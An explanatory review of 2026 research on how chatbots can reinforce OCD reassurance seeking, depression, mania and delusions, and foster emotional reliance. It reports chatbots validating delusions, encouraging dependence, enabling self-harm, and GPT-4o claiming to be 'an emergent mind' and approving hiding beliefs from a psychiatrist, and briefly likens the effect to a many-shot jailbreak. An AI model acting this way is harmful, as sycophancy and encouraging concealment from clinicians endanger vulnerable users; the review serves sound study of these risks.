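Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, describe a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop. It begins when a chatbot gives a reply that would help most people but reinforces the process behind this user's difficulty, perhaps by briefly relieving a fear or making a shaky belief feel confirmed. The user returns with the same fear or belief, and the chatbot bases its next reply on a history that includes its own earlier support for it.

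The conversation history matters because language models pick up patterns from the text they receive (in-context learning). This lets a chatbot match a user's writing style after seeing two of their letters, but it can also lead it to adopt a user's delusion. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) compares the process to a known attack on safety training, in which someone fills a conversation with examples of forbidden behaviour until the model produces more of it. A user who is becoming unwell may unintentionally do much the same by filling the conversation with delusional statements.

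Chatbot conversations long enough to strengthen harmful beliefs and habits are fairly new. The original ChatGPT could take in only about 3,000 words at a time, while some current models accept over a million tokens (words or parts of words).

### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive thoughts and repeat certain acts to relieve the distress these thoughts cause. Between 1% and 3% of people have it at some point in their lives, according to *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*. A driver with OCD might fear that he has hit a cyclist and ask his wife whether he would have felt the bump. Her answer calms him, which makes him more likely to ask again after the next drive.

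The best-supported psychological treatment is exposure and response prevention. The driver would take the same road and then not go back to check or ask anyone about it. He would learn from the difference between the disaster he expected and what happened, and from finding that he can bear not knowing.

Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) argue in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* that chatbots could undermine this learning by ending the uncertainty too soon. Other people limit reassurance because they get tired, push back or follow a therapist's request to stop answering. A chatbot immediately answers questions about this particular road and cyclist at any hour, and the driver can rephrase them until an answer satisfies him.

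A man asks a chatbot, for the ninth time that day, whether he might have hit someone while driving. The reply "It's very unlikely that you hit anyone" is kind and accurate, so it would pass a test for flattery or factual errors, but reassuring him each time he asks can strengthen his habit of seeking reassurance.

This account is plausible, but Zaboski and colleagues acknowledge that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning that treatment depends on. They make six predictions and describe the results that would refute each. One prediction is that a patient's reasons for using a chatbot should predict the outcome of treatment better than how often they use it.

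Checking and reassurance seeking are older than chatbots. Adults interviewed for *Interactions of Technology and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Symptomatology in Adults* described how search engines, social media and messaging apps fed these habits. One had spent hours every day researching diet after seeing a video about a patient with liver disease. Some people with these habits may just be using a chatbot in place of a search engine.

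### Hopelessness in depression

Depression often involves harsh beliefs about oneself, hopelessness and withdrawal from other people, and each can strengthen the others. Suppose the man with the missed deadlines writes that he will skip a friend's birthday because nobody wants him there. The chatbot replies that his feeling is understandable after a separation, and that he should be gentle with himself and rest.

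That advice would help many tired people. But he stays at home, nobody calls, and the next evening he tells the chatbot that the silence proves he was right. If the chatbot sympathises again, it is now sympathising with a man whose friends seem to have abandoned him. A counsellor would sympathise too, but might treat "nobody wants me there" as a prediction and suggest that he test it by going for half an hour.

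### Grand and threatening ideas in mania and psychosis

In mania, people feel unusually confident and driven, and need little sleep. In psychosis, people lose touch with reality, often through hallucinations or delusions (beliefs that don't change in the face of contrary evidence). People vulnerable to psychosis may see a threat or hidden meaning in neutral events.

A woman who has slept three hours a night for a week might tell a chatbot about her plan for a company that will end poverty. If the chatbot responds with enthusiasm and a launch schedule, as would suit most founders, it could help her spend her savings during a manic episode. Another user might believe that his neighbours' lights flash in code. If the chatbot helps him log the flashes, his suspicion will start to seem supported by evidence.

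Experts disagree about whether a chatbot should challenge a user's delusion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven criteria for replies to people with psychosis, drawn up in consultation with three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists. The criteria say that a reply should refer the user to professional help and should not validate, add to or challenge the delusion, because a user who is challenged might look for more evidence. Nicholls and colleagues also treat validation as a fault, but they count challenging a delusion as a safe behaviour, so the same reply could pass one test and fail the other.

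### What 810 simulated conversations showed

Weilnhammer and colleagues built a test called SIM-VAIL to look for these loops. They gave simulated users one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment, which involves fear of abandonment and frequent requests for reassurance. Each user also had one of six aims:

- to have a belief confirmed
- to get permission for something risky, or help with it
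- to get reassurance that would let them avoid what they feared
- to become close to the chatbot and rely on it
- to play down their symptoms
- to glorify distress or an extreme state of mind

One study simulated conversations between 30 user profiles and nine chatbots, with three conversations per pairing and 810 in all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users and adapted each message to the chatbot's last reply. Conversations lasted at most ten turns, with a median of eight. Automated graders gave each turn and each whole conversation 13 scores from 1 to 10, including a general score for concerning behaviour and scores for specific risks such as reinforcing harmful beliefs, encouraging dependence and helping with dangerous plans.

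The chatbots' replies were most concerning for simulated users with psychosis or mania, less so for those with depression or insecure attachment, and least for those with OCD. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply for users with mania or psychosis. The chatbots did worst with users who wanted to glorify their state, rely on the chatbot or do something risky. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims received less concerning replies, so a user's aim alone doesn't explain the results.

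The kind of harm also varied. The chatbots tended to encourage dependence or avoidance in users with depression, OCD or insecure attachment. With mania and psychosis, they did more overt harm, such as endorsing harm to others. Their replies did more to enable self-harm when depressed users romanticised their distress.

The low scores for OCD seem to conflict with the argument that chatbots feed reassurance seeking. Users who wanted reassurance also received the least concerning replies of any group. Chatbots may handle these users better than Zaboski and colleagues fear, but ten turns may also be too few to show the harm, since reassurance maintains OCD through repetition over days and weeks.

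Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02), and Grok 4 had the highest. The eight chatbots other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave at least one reply that scored 7 or higher in at least two-thirds of their conversations.

### Changing one message early

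The researchers next tested whether a single change could interrupt the loop. In each of 482 conversations, they found the first reply that scored at least 7 and reran the conversation from that point in two versions.

In one experiment, a language model rewrote the user message that came just before a concerning reply, making it calmer, and the chatbot answered both versions. Its replies to the calmer messages were much less concerning.

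In the other experiment, the researchers kept the user's message but replaced the chatbot's concerning reply with a safer one, then let the simulated user and the chatbot continue. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning than in the unchanged version, and the difference lasted for the five turns they followed, with no clear sign of fading. But the difference was small, about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale.

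A developer could use this finding by checking replies for early signs of escalation and rewriting them before users see them. *AI Psychosis* (2026) supports a similar approach. It found that delusion-related language increased over long conversations, but that giving the model a running score of such language after each turn reduced or reversed the increase. In SIM-VAIL, though, correcting one reply only slightly improved the rest of the conversation, so a developer would probably have to keep correcting replies.

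### How far to trust the simulations

SIM-VAIL's simulated users had instructions to draw out unsafe replies, so the results show how badly a chatbot can behave under pressure. A typical depressed user would probably see fewer bad replies. The pressure may also partly explain why replies got worse over the conversation, because simulated users who pushed harder over time could cause this even if the earlier messages had no effect. The rewriting experiments fit this explanation, since a calmer user message made far more difference than a safer earlier reply.

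Doctors agreed only modestly about what was concerning. When 27 of them rated single exchanges, the correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange was 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between a doctor and the automated grader was 0.49, so the grader agreed with doctors about as closely as they agreed with each other. But only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. Seeing only one exchange at a time also makes a loop hard to recognise. A psychiatrist on the research team who scored whole conversations agreed with the grader more closely (0.73), though he had helped to design the test.

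Claude Sonnet 4.5's score warrants some caution because Claude models played the users and graded the replies. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from 1.02 to 1.9, still well below the 3.02 that the Claude graders gave the runner-up.

The companies have since replaced the tested models with newer ones. The researchers also accessed the tested models through programming interfaces, without some of the protections in the public apps. Most people who report delusions linked to a chatbot had used it for far longer than ten turns.

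### How a user and a chatbot can share a delusion

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to chatbots. A user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats it as reasonable. The user takes this as confirmation from a knowledgeable outsider and states the suspicion more firmly, which shapes the chatbot's next reply. As the user grows attached to the chatbot and sees fewer people, others have fewer chances to question the belief.

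People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence, so the researchers expect them to be at particular risk. Loneliness adds to the risk because it leads to more and longer conversations.

Researchers tested whether a chatbot and its user can increase each other's paranoia by having one copy of GPT-4o mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play a chatbot. The two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Across 300 simulations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But the researchers had instructed the chatbots to adopt set personas, some of which reinforced paranoia. The experiment shows that such a loop can occur between two language models, but a person might react differently.

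*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a chatbot's agreement can lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief.

A user who misjudges why a chatbot agrees with him could become confident in a false belief even if his arithmetic is correct. Suppose he thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that his colleagues are plotting against him. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, so he doubles the odds each time it agrees. After five agreeing replies the odds are 32 to 9, or 78%, and after ten they are 1,024 to 9, or 99%. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its replies were no evidence and he should still be at 10%.

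Requiring the chatbot to state only facts reduces the problem in the formal model but doesn't remove it. For instance, a chatbot could mention only the true details that fit a plot.

### How conversation history changes the replies

Nicholls and colleagues directly tested the effect of conversation history. One researcher played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man, in a 116-turn conversation with GPT-5 in which Lee came to believe that reality was a computer simulation. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and described itself as conscious.

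The researchers then gave five models all of this conversation, the first 50 turns or none of it, followed by a test message. They presented the earlier replies to each model as its own. In one test message, Lee considers stopping his psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the new replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as validating the delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as showing concern or suggesting outside help.

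| Model | Average risk | Average protection | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | No clear change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | More risk |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | More risk, less protection |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | More protection |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Less risk, more protection |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full conversation history. With no history, it denied being conscious, but after 116 turns it called itself "an emergent mind". It also approved of hiding the simulation beliefs from a psychiatrist. Grok changed little because its replies were already risky at the first message. The two safer models became more protective as evidence of illness built up. When they changed course, they often took responsibility for the earlier replies so that the user, Lee, wouldn't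 feel betrayed.

Long histories therefore don't necessarily weaken a model's safeguards. However, the study used only one invented history and collected one reply per test message in each condition. The raters also knew how much history the model had received, although they didn't know which model they were scoring.

Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) studied responses to a more slowly developing illness in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. They sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a stressed and sleepless user who gradually became psychotic. Four trained psychology students judged when each model began to treat the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

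The researchers criticise Claude Haiku 4.5 for treating mild oddities as illness too soon, which could alienate someone who is only tired and stressed. GPT-5.1 Instant, by contrast, recognised the problem but kept offering its own support and never suggested taking a break from the chatbot.

### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages, mostly from chats with GPT-4o, and had newer models answer the same user messages. An automated grader checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring love for the user.

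In the original conversations, an average of 86.2% of replies showed the delusional behaviour the researchers were looking for, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Much of this difference arises because the researchers picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When GPT-4o itself answered the same messages again, its rate was only 50.3%, so the fairer comparison is between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. Not every company's models improved steadily, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 64.1%.

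Longer conversation histories made some chatbot behaviours worse. Adding 350 messages before the test raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when users expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also endorsed delusions more often and discouraged violence less often when it had more history. Imitation could explain part of this, because a longer history contains more bad replies to copy. After the researchers accounted for imitation, 100 extra messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points.

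These results are less encouraging than those for GPT-5.2 in the study with Lee. Lee's history builds steadily towards an obvious delusion, while real conversations wander, which may make the danger harder to recognise. The researchers also used different models and much longer histories, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

In all three studies, the user's messages stayed the same whatever the model replied. A better answer on day 5 might have led a real person to call a doctor, and a worse one might have sped up the decline.

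### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how users and chatbots reinforce each other, using 390,447 messages from the chats of 19 people who had delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion, meaning a belief in something impossible or highly implausible.

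The researchers then built a statistical model to predict the next label from the earlier ones. In simplified form:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + sum of (β × z) over two paths of influence

Each speaker has two paths, one from the other party's earlier messages and one from the speaker's own, so two speakers have four. Each delusional message raises z for its path, and z then fades by a fixed proportion every turn. The number β measures how strongly that path acts.

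| Path | Strength (β) | Turns until half the influence has faded | Average influence on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but this effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot affected users less strongly but for longer. On average, the largest influence was the effect of the chatbot's earlier replies on its later ones. An increase of 1.09 in the log-odds roughly triples the odds that a reply will endorse a delusion.

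Reducing flattery may not be enough to stop a chatbot from reinforcing delusions. Once it has endorsed one, that reply stays in the conversation history and makes further endorsements more likely, so developers also need to test whether the chatbot can recover from a bad reply. Starting a new conversation with memory switched off would keep that reply from influencing later ones, but the user would still hold the belief.

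The statistical model predicted users' messages much better when it included the chatbot's influence. This is evidence for a loop, but it doesn't prove that the chatbot's messages affected the users'. A third factor, such as a week without sleep, could make a user's messages more delusional and also lead the user to write things that draw delusional replies. The labels also contain errors, since most human raters disagreed with the language model on about a third of the user messages it labelled as delusional.

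### The 185 reports

In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (2026), Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues at King's College London looked at what happened to people outside their chatbot conversations. They analysed 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. Users themselves sent 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners, friends and others sent the other 90. ChatGPT featured in 68% of the reports.

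Pairs of clinically experienced raters read each report. They found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 (55%), and 50 of those also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Grandiose beliefs appeared in 58 of the 102 and beliefs about persecution in 35. The most common theme was that the AI was conscious (47), though the form for relatives and friends asked about this directly, which probably raised the number.

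Of all 185 reports, 57% mentioned isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% job loss. About a third mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, and 6% a psychotic disorder. Four reports from relatives or others described a death by suicide.

The count of 102 is uncertain. Before a third rater settled disagreements, the raters agreed only moderately on whether a report described a delusion, because many accounts were short and didn't make clear how firmly the person held the belief. The figure of 50 could also be too low, since validation may have occurred without being reported. On the other hand, nobody checked the reports against the conversations.

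### Why the reports show neither frequency nor cause

The 185 reports can't show how common such harm is, because they came from people who chose to write to a group for those harmed by chatbots. The 55% applies only to those people, not to chatbot users in general. The researchers don't know how many others had similar experiences and never wrote, or how many used chatbots just as heavily without harm.

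The reports can't establish cause either, because they have no comparison group. Reese and colleagues put the share of people with psychotic disorders at about 3%. If ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users resemble the general population, about 27 million of them have such a disorder, and many would have an episode while using ChatGPT even if the chatbot had no effect on them. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Nicholls and colleagues cite, has the same limitation because it counts signs of illness regardless of their cause.

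The illness may also begin before the heavy chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less and has more to say, and someone developing psychosis often withdraws from friends. Either person might then spend more time with a chatbot, and relatives could later mistake this early symptom for the cause of the illness.

One view is that chatbots reveal an illness already under way or shape its content. Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* points out that people had delusions about radios, satellites and implanted chips long before chatbots. But a chatbot, unlike a radio, may agree with a delusion and add details. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) uses the term "AI-associated psychosis" instead of the popular "AI psychosis" to describe a link without asserting a cause, but neither term is a recognised diagnosis.

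Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States searched patient records for mentions of AI and found 28 patients whose chatbot use appeared to have worsened a psychotic state, according to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026). That was 0.013% of the centre's psychiatric patients. The true share is probably higher, since doctors don't routinely ask about chatbots.

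The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing distorted ideas in 18 of the 28 cases and had become the object of the delusion in 6. In 3 it seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person, and in 1 it had helped to build the delusion. Most cases therefore fit the view that the illness had already begun. But Dolan (2026) reports in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* that 61% of these patients were having their first psychotic episode. Those patients and their families had no earlier episode to alert them.

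A chatbot can also do serious harm without causing the illness. Mehta and colleagues note that unusual beliefs are fairly common and become a clinical problem when a person is preoccupied with them, convinced of them or distressed by them. A chatbot that supports such a belief through hours of conversation could increase both preoccupation and conviction. If it also encourages the user to hide the belief from a psychiatrist, as GPT-4o did with Lee, it could delay treatment.

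Researchers cannot ethically induce delusions in people to test whether chatbots contribute to them, but hospitals could ask every patient with a first psychotic episode about recent chatbot use, and ask similar people who haven't become ill the same questions. With the patients' consent, researchers could then read their conversations to see whether the first signs of illness appeared before or after heavy use began.

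## Relying on a chatbot in place of other people

People can also drift away from friends and family without having a delusion, for instance because they find it easiest to talk to a chatbot about a bad day.

Emotional reliance means turning to a chatbot for comfort or decisions so much that it displaces other people or one's own judgement. It is different from frequent use. A programmer who sends 80 messages a day about code may not rely on the chatbot emotionally. The man with the missed deadlines might send only five messages a night, but he is emotionally reliant on the chatbot if he used to spend that half-hour on the phone to his sister and now won't reply to his wife until he has checked the wording with it.

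When OpenAI looks for emotional reliance in ChatGPT conversations, it similarly distinguishes healthy engagement from signs that someone is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. Researchers often measure only how much people use a chatbot, which is easier to record than what they have stopped doing.

### How reliance can form

A chatbot is available when other people aren't. For Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* (2025), researchers asked people when they turned to chatbots for support and repeatedly heard "When I'm alone." People wrote to chatbots late at night, during insomnia, after a work meeting or before a date. A friend might answer one message at two in the morning, but probably wouldn't keep up a long conversation.

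Users also don't have to support a chatbot in return, whereas friends have troubles of their own and expect to be heard too. Some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants turned to a chatbot to avoid burdening their friends. This may spare the friends, but helping each other is one way people become close, so a user who stops confiding in friends may find that they confide less as well.

When a chatbot's memory is switched on, the user doesn't have to explain who everyone is in each new conversation. He can write "she did it again" and get a reply about his mother-in-law. A new friend or counsellor might need weeks to learn as much, so the chatbot may become harder to give up the longer he uses it.

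The replies may also give him little reason to go elsewhere, since many end with an offer to continue. Vecchione and colleagues list weak ways of ending a conversation among the features that kept their participants coming back, and they argue that companies optimise chatbots for engagement rather than well-being. The incentive is mixed, because a subscriber who talks for longer pays the same fee and costs the company more to serve, but the company loses income when a subscriber no longer needs the product.

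A counsellor plans for the relationship with a client to end. She agrees on a number of sessions or a date to review them, ends each session on time even if the client has more to say, and asks who else he can talk to between appointments. As he improves, she sees him less often, and she counts it as a success when he stops coming. Some clients do become dependent on their therapists, and a colleague can point this out in supervision.

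Most of Vecchione and colleagues' participants used the chatbot when a therapist was unavailable or a worry seemed too small to bring to a friend, not to replace anyone. One said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't." For someone in that position, heavy use may result from isolation rather than cause it.

### The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how chatbot use affects loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. The researchers recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk with a neutral voice or talk with a more engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Each of the nine combinations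 had about 109 people.

None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. However, whichever condition they were in, participants who chose to use the chatbot more tended to be lonelier, to socialise less and to depend more on it. The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that this surprised the researchers, who found that voice mode made no difference.

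A companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), presents voice more favourably, associating it with better emotional well-being after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. The unadjusted comparison is safer, because participants decided how long to use the chatbot after the researchers had assigned them to voice or text. People who talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes may be quite unlike people who type to it for 20 minutes, so adjusting for time can undo the balance that random assignment created.

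Voice and topic made no detectable difference in the trial. But because every group used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether daily use of ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

The same companion report covers ordinary ChatGPT use and includes a survey of more than 4,000 users. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or task-oriented way. A small group of heavy users had conversations full of emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of whether the AI was conscious. As in the trial, the heaviest users (roughly the top tenth) showed more signs of emotional dependence and felt that they socialised less, though this group would barely affect an average across all users.

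### Loneliness as a cause of heavy use

Lonely people may use chatbots more, so a survey could find a strong link between heavy use and loneliness even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. For example, if 200 of 1,000 users are very lonely, and half of them use a chatbot heavily compared with a tenth of the other 800, then 100 of the 180 heavy users (56%) would be very lonely, compared with 12% of the 820 lighter users.

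*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) surveyed the same people several times over 12 months, which can show whether chatbot use or loneliness changed first. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 adults in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia completed at least one of four surveys, and 979 completed all four. The surveys asked about social uses of chatbots, including companionship and advice on life decisions.

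Folk and Dunn found that the link between social chatbot use and loneliness depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a loss of connection. They call the analysis exploratory and urge caution. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is at least as good as the evidence for the reverse, and both could be true.

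Chatbot use can come before loneliness without causing it. Someone who moves to a new city may start asking a chatbot for advice in the first week and feel lonely by the tenth, because of the move.

Random assignment deals with this problem by making recent moves, divorces and shyness about equally common in every group, but it only helps measure the effects of what the researchers assign. Fang and colleagues assigned voice and topic, so their trial is good evidence about those. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the trial is no better than a survey for measuring the effect of the amount of use. To test that, researchers could ask a random half of a group of heavy users to cut down for a month, then compare how lonely the two halves felt.

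People who chat because a trial pays them may not become attached to a chatbot in the same way as someone who turns to one after a bereavement. Few trials last long enough to detect reliance that builds up over a year, and researchers can't ethically tell people to give up their friends for a chatbot. Surveys will probably remain the main evidence on long-term reliance.

### Effects on how people see their friends

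People may start to feel differently about their friends before they start seeing them less. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to use no chatbot.

People with the agreeing chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. On a seven-point scale, the gap was 0.37 points smaller than among people with the neutral chatbot. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. They rated their satisfaction with their social interactions slightly lower, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with others.

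The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. A shorter experiment with 592 people supports this. After one conversation, participants who had talked to an agreeing chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand their situation than those who had talked to a neutral one. They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about it enough, which could keep someone from asking a friend who would have disagreed.

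These effects are small, and nobody in the three-week trial measurably withdrew from other people. Lower satisfaction might be the first stage of replacing other people with a chatbot, or it might fade as the novelty wears off. The comparison was with a neutral chatbot, so the effects come from the chatbot agreeing with users, which many of them prefer, rather than from chatbot use itself.

### The trial of personalised models

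*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot that remembers personal details about them, as they should if such memory makes people attached. The 992 participants talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions: one that started afresh each day, one that received summaries of the earlier conversations, and one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant had filled in beforehand.

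Participants felt closer to the chatbot with every session. Average closeness did not differ significantly between the versions without personal information (4.16), with memory (4.18) and with the questionnaire (4.22). Ibrahim and colleagues' participants also felt increasingly understood over three weeks, although their chatbots forgot everything after each conversation. Repeated conversation seems to be enough to create some closeness, at least over days or weeks.

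Memory did seem to affect what people revealed. The number of personal details in participants' messages rose faster when the chatbot remembered them than when it started fresh, but participants did not rate their conversations as more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by Kirk and colleagues. In that trial, the chatbot's access to past chats had no effect on people's social or emotional health, but it made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool.

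The study also measured how comfortable people felt asking others for advice. After five days, participants whose chatbot had memory or no personal information were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts than they had been at the start. The questionnaire group did not show this decline. At the end, they were 0.30 points more comfortable asking experts than participants whose chatbot had no personal information. They were also 0.25 points more comfortable asking friends, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

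Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot drawing on a questionnaire seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. A chatbot that recalls yesterday's conversation behaves more like a friend. This is an interpretation of one result, and the researchers didn't test it directly.

It is also unclear whether using a chatbot caused the decline, because all three groups used one. The topics may have contributed. In one session, participants explored their personal boundaries, and the suggestions included thinking of a relationship that often drained their energy, which might make anyone less inclined to ask friends for help. After the study, participants were also more willing to say that people may seek care and friendship from chatbots, but there was no group without a chatbot for comparison on this either.

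### What companion products suggest

Studies of companion products can show how a chatbot might take the place of other people, but the users of these products differ from people who open ChatGPT to plan a week. Many of them chose the product for company and may already have been lonely.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the characters more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. After accounting for time spent with others, the link between chatbot use and well-being was no longer significant.

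This pattern is consistent with chatbots displacing people and the resulting lack of human contact causing the harm. But the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, so participants may have lost touch with friends before turning to the characters. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants also didn't take the second survey.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that using a companion chatbot had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. However, participants who most wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported greater effects on their relationships with family and friends. Some users could therefore be affected more than the average result suggests.

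### When chatbots ease loneliness

Some experiments have found that chatbots make people less lonely. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* describes experiments in which talking to a caring chatbot eased loneliness as much as talking to a person. People who used the chatbot daily for a week felt relief throughout, though each effect was temporary. Hedrih's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (2025) reports that severely lonely students in China became less lonely over five months of using Replika.

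Researchers at the University of British Columbia got a different result when they compared a chatbot with a stranger. For two weeks, first-semester students sent a daily message either to a fellow student or to Sam, a chatbot the team designed as an ideal supportive friend. A third group kept a journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports that only texting with another student reduced loneliness over time. Metko explains that the paired students had met in person at the start, so their contact was not limited to texting.

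A chatbot may relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how many people the user knows, which would reconcile the findings. A fellow student, by contrast, can become a friend, introduce other friends or save a seat in a lecture. Temporary relief is still worth having for someone who can't sleep and has nobody to call, and it does harm only if it replaces the effort to meet people.

Chatbots can also help users talk to others. Some participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study used them to put feelings into words or rehearse difficult conversations. The man with the missed deadlines might practise telling his sister that his wife has left, then ring her. If he practises every night and never rings, he is using the rehearsal to avoid the call. Interviews can show that both happen, but they can't measure how often rehearsal leads to a real conversation.

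### Losing a familiar model

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said GPT-5 was better at avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The change may have been hardest on users who already relied on GPT-4o in this way, though it was meant to protect them.

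Vecchione and colleagues found that model updates disrupted relationships their participants had built with a chatbot. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, that documented grief among members when one model version replaced another.

Protests over a change to a chatbot don't by themselves show that users relied on it emotionally. Some users had built working routines around GPT-4o or preferred its prose, and people complain about most changes to software they use daily. Grief over a lost personality is better evidence of attachment, though it comes from people who chose to post about it. An update can change a chatbot's manner overnight, whereas a counsellor who is leaving usually tells clients well ahead and uses the last sessions to prepare them.

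OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that this came to about 1.2 million people, based on more than 800 million weekly users. The user estimate is as sensitive to false alarms as the one for suicidal planning, which was also 0.15%.

It may also miss people, because the company can see only what users write. Users who tell ChatGPT that they love it are easy to count, but someone who has stopped calling friends and asks it every evening what to do about work may never write anything that looks like attachment.

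### Testing whether chatbots encourage dependence

OpenAI now tests models for emotional reliance before releasing them. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, its automated grader found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 followed the company's guidelines 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version. Clinicians who compared the new version with GPT-4o found that it gave 42% fewer undesirable replies. Across OpenAI's mental health tests, clinicians agreed with each other on whether a reply was undesirable 71% to 77% of the time.

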